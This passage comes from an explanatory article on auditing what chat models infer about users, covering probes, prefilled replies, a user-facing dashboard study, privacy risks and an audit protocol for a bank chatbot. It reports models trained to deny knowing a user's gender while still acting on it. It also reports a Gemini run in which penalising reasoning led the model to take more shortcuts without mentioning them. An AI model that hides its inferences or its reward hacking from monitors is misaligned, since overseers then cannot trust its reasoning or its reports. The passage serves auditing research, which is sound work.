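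The researchers then had a smaller model act as the auditor and guess the hidden gender. It was right more than 90% of the time when they wrote the beginning of the audited model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:". Having the audited model write the user's next message worked about as well. Reading the activations also helped, though less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using what it knows, so the information may not be active then. In the bank example, the auditor should therefore read the activations when the model gives investment advice, as well as when it denies knowing the user's class.

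The experiment shows that further training on selected examples can make what a chat model states about its users differ from the information it uses. It doesn't show that ordinary post-training does this, because the researchers deliberately trained for both behaviors. Each copy also learned one gender for all its users rather than inferring it from the conversation.

Google found a similar separation, though it involved shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) rather than user traits. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the model's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose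 by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. So the model may have discussed many shortcuts in fewer words instead of hiding them completely. In a comparable run where the grading no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. It was a small run and not part of any released model.

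A penalty on reasoning about class could have the same result. So the fact that newer models mention the user's identity less often in their reasoning is not evidence that identity affects them less. But if a model can only infer a user's class by writing out the steps, training it not to write them could also remove the effect of class.

### Showing users what the model infers

Users as well as auditors could use these readings. The Harvard group's dashboard showed users the chatbot's current reading of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation. It also let them hold a trait at a value they chose and have the chatbot answer again.

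Chen and colleagues tested it with 11 women and 8 men, most of them students or researchers. Participants asked for help choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip and designing an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with the readings visible, and one with the readings and controls.

After six messages, the readings matched participants' own reports of their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Over the whole conversation they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The researchers didn't ask about socioeconomic status, so the study can't show how accurate those readings were. Some readings that were wrong about the user still explained the chatbot's behavior. One man got suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman.

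Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the readings, and correct readings tended to increase that trust. The trust could be misplaced, since a chatbot can identify someone's gender correctly and still design a bad exercise plan. The controls also gave participants reasons for distrust. Three of them got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman whose answers improved this way said "it felt like there was an extra filter over it". Another participant asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got only eight days after changing his socioeconomic status setting to a lower one.

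Participants strongly wanted to see the readings (6.11 on a seven-point scale) and to use the controls (6.00). They were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary chatbot. But the group was small, highly educated and mostly from science or technology backgrounds. A single session also can't show whether people would keep checking the readings once the novelty wore off. Huang and colleagues note that earlier tools for explaining AI decisions often did little to stop people from relying on them too much.

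### The same tool can profile users

A probe that shows a user what the chatbot infers about her income can also show it to the company. Seven of the 19 participants worried about their privacy, and three of them mentioned targeted advertising. Huang and colleagues raise the same concern about tools that read what a model has inferred from months of conversations. They imagine a user who keeps getting low-sodium recipes and short walking routes because the assistant has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she mentioned once. A tool that showed her this inference would let her correct it, but an insurer could use the same tool to find people who might be ill.

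Probes are well suited to profiling because they need little computing power. Each one in the Harvard study takes only 5,120 multiplications and a sum, a tiny fraction of the computation the model does to write one word. A company could run one on every conversation without asking users anything, although the readings would often be wrong.

Withholding such tools would do little to protect users from the company, which already has the model and can train its own probes with a few thousand labeled conversations. It would mainly hinder users and outside auditors. Restricting what happens to the readings seems more useful. An audit of the bank's chatbot needs only average differences between groups, so auditors can work with volunteers and invented users and delete individual readings afterward. A dashboard can show users its readings without storing them. If a company keeps them, Huang and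 colleagues argue that people should be able to see, correct, delete and transfer them.

### A protocol for the bank's chatbot

A full audit that also asks what post-training changed could go as follows.

1. Take the base model and the version from each later training stage, and give them all the same text format. This follows the before-and-after test described earlier. Outsiders studying a commercial assistant usually have to skip this step and any step that needs activations.
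2. Collect natural conversations from volunteers who have reported their income and education, and add the investment question at the end, with the same finances for everyone. Make matched copies that change one cue to class, plus a neutral copy and one with an unrelated edit.
3. Train a class probe and a word-count classifier on the same conversations, and test both on new people. Check the probe on neutral messages too, since it may favor one class by default, as the gender probe in *What gives you away* favored "male".
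4. Measure the difference in advice between the matched copies. Then move the activations from one copy's position along the class direction to the other's, and compare the result with random directions.
5. In separate copies of the conversation, ask the model about the user's class, both directly and with the beginning of its reply already written.
6. Repeat the test with the names of real people as well as invented ones.

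Natural conversations make the test more realistic, but the difference in answers may be small. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, benefits and other serious matters to real conversations, the answers differed most by users' ethnicity and by where they were born or lived. Differences by education, which is related to class, were among the smallest. An audit that tests only class could therefore miss larger differences.

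Real names matter because a model may recognize someone, as Claude did with some AI researchers. The auditor could use public figures known to have grown up rich or poor. A model may associate these people with much more than class, so the auditor should compare them with invented people who have the same background and finances.

The results can then help distinguish between the effects post-training might have had. The table lists some possible changes from the base model to the final version.

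| Class readable from activations | Model states class when asked | Difference in advice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Less often | Same | Post-training hid the inference |
| Same | Same | Smaller | Post-training reduced its effect |
| More accurately | Same | Same | The model infers class better, or the probe can read it more easily |
| Less accurately | Less often | Smaller | Post-training weakened the inference |

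If the results match the first row, the auditor can check them further using the replies with a prewritten beginning. If the model usually completes these with the user's correct class, but otherwise answers that it doesn't know, it can still produce the guess and has only stopped giving it unprompted.
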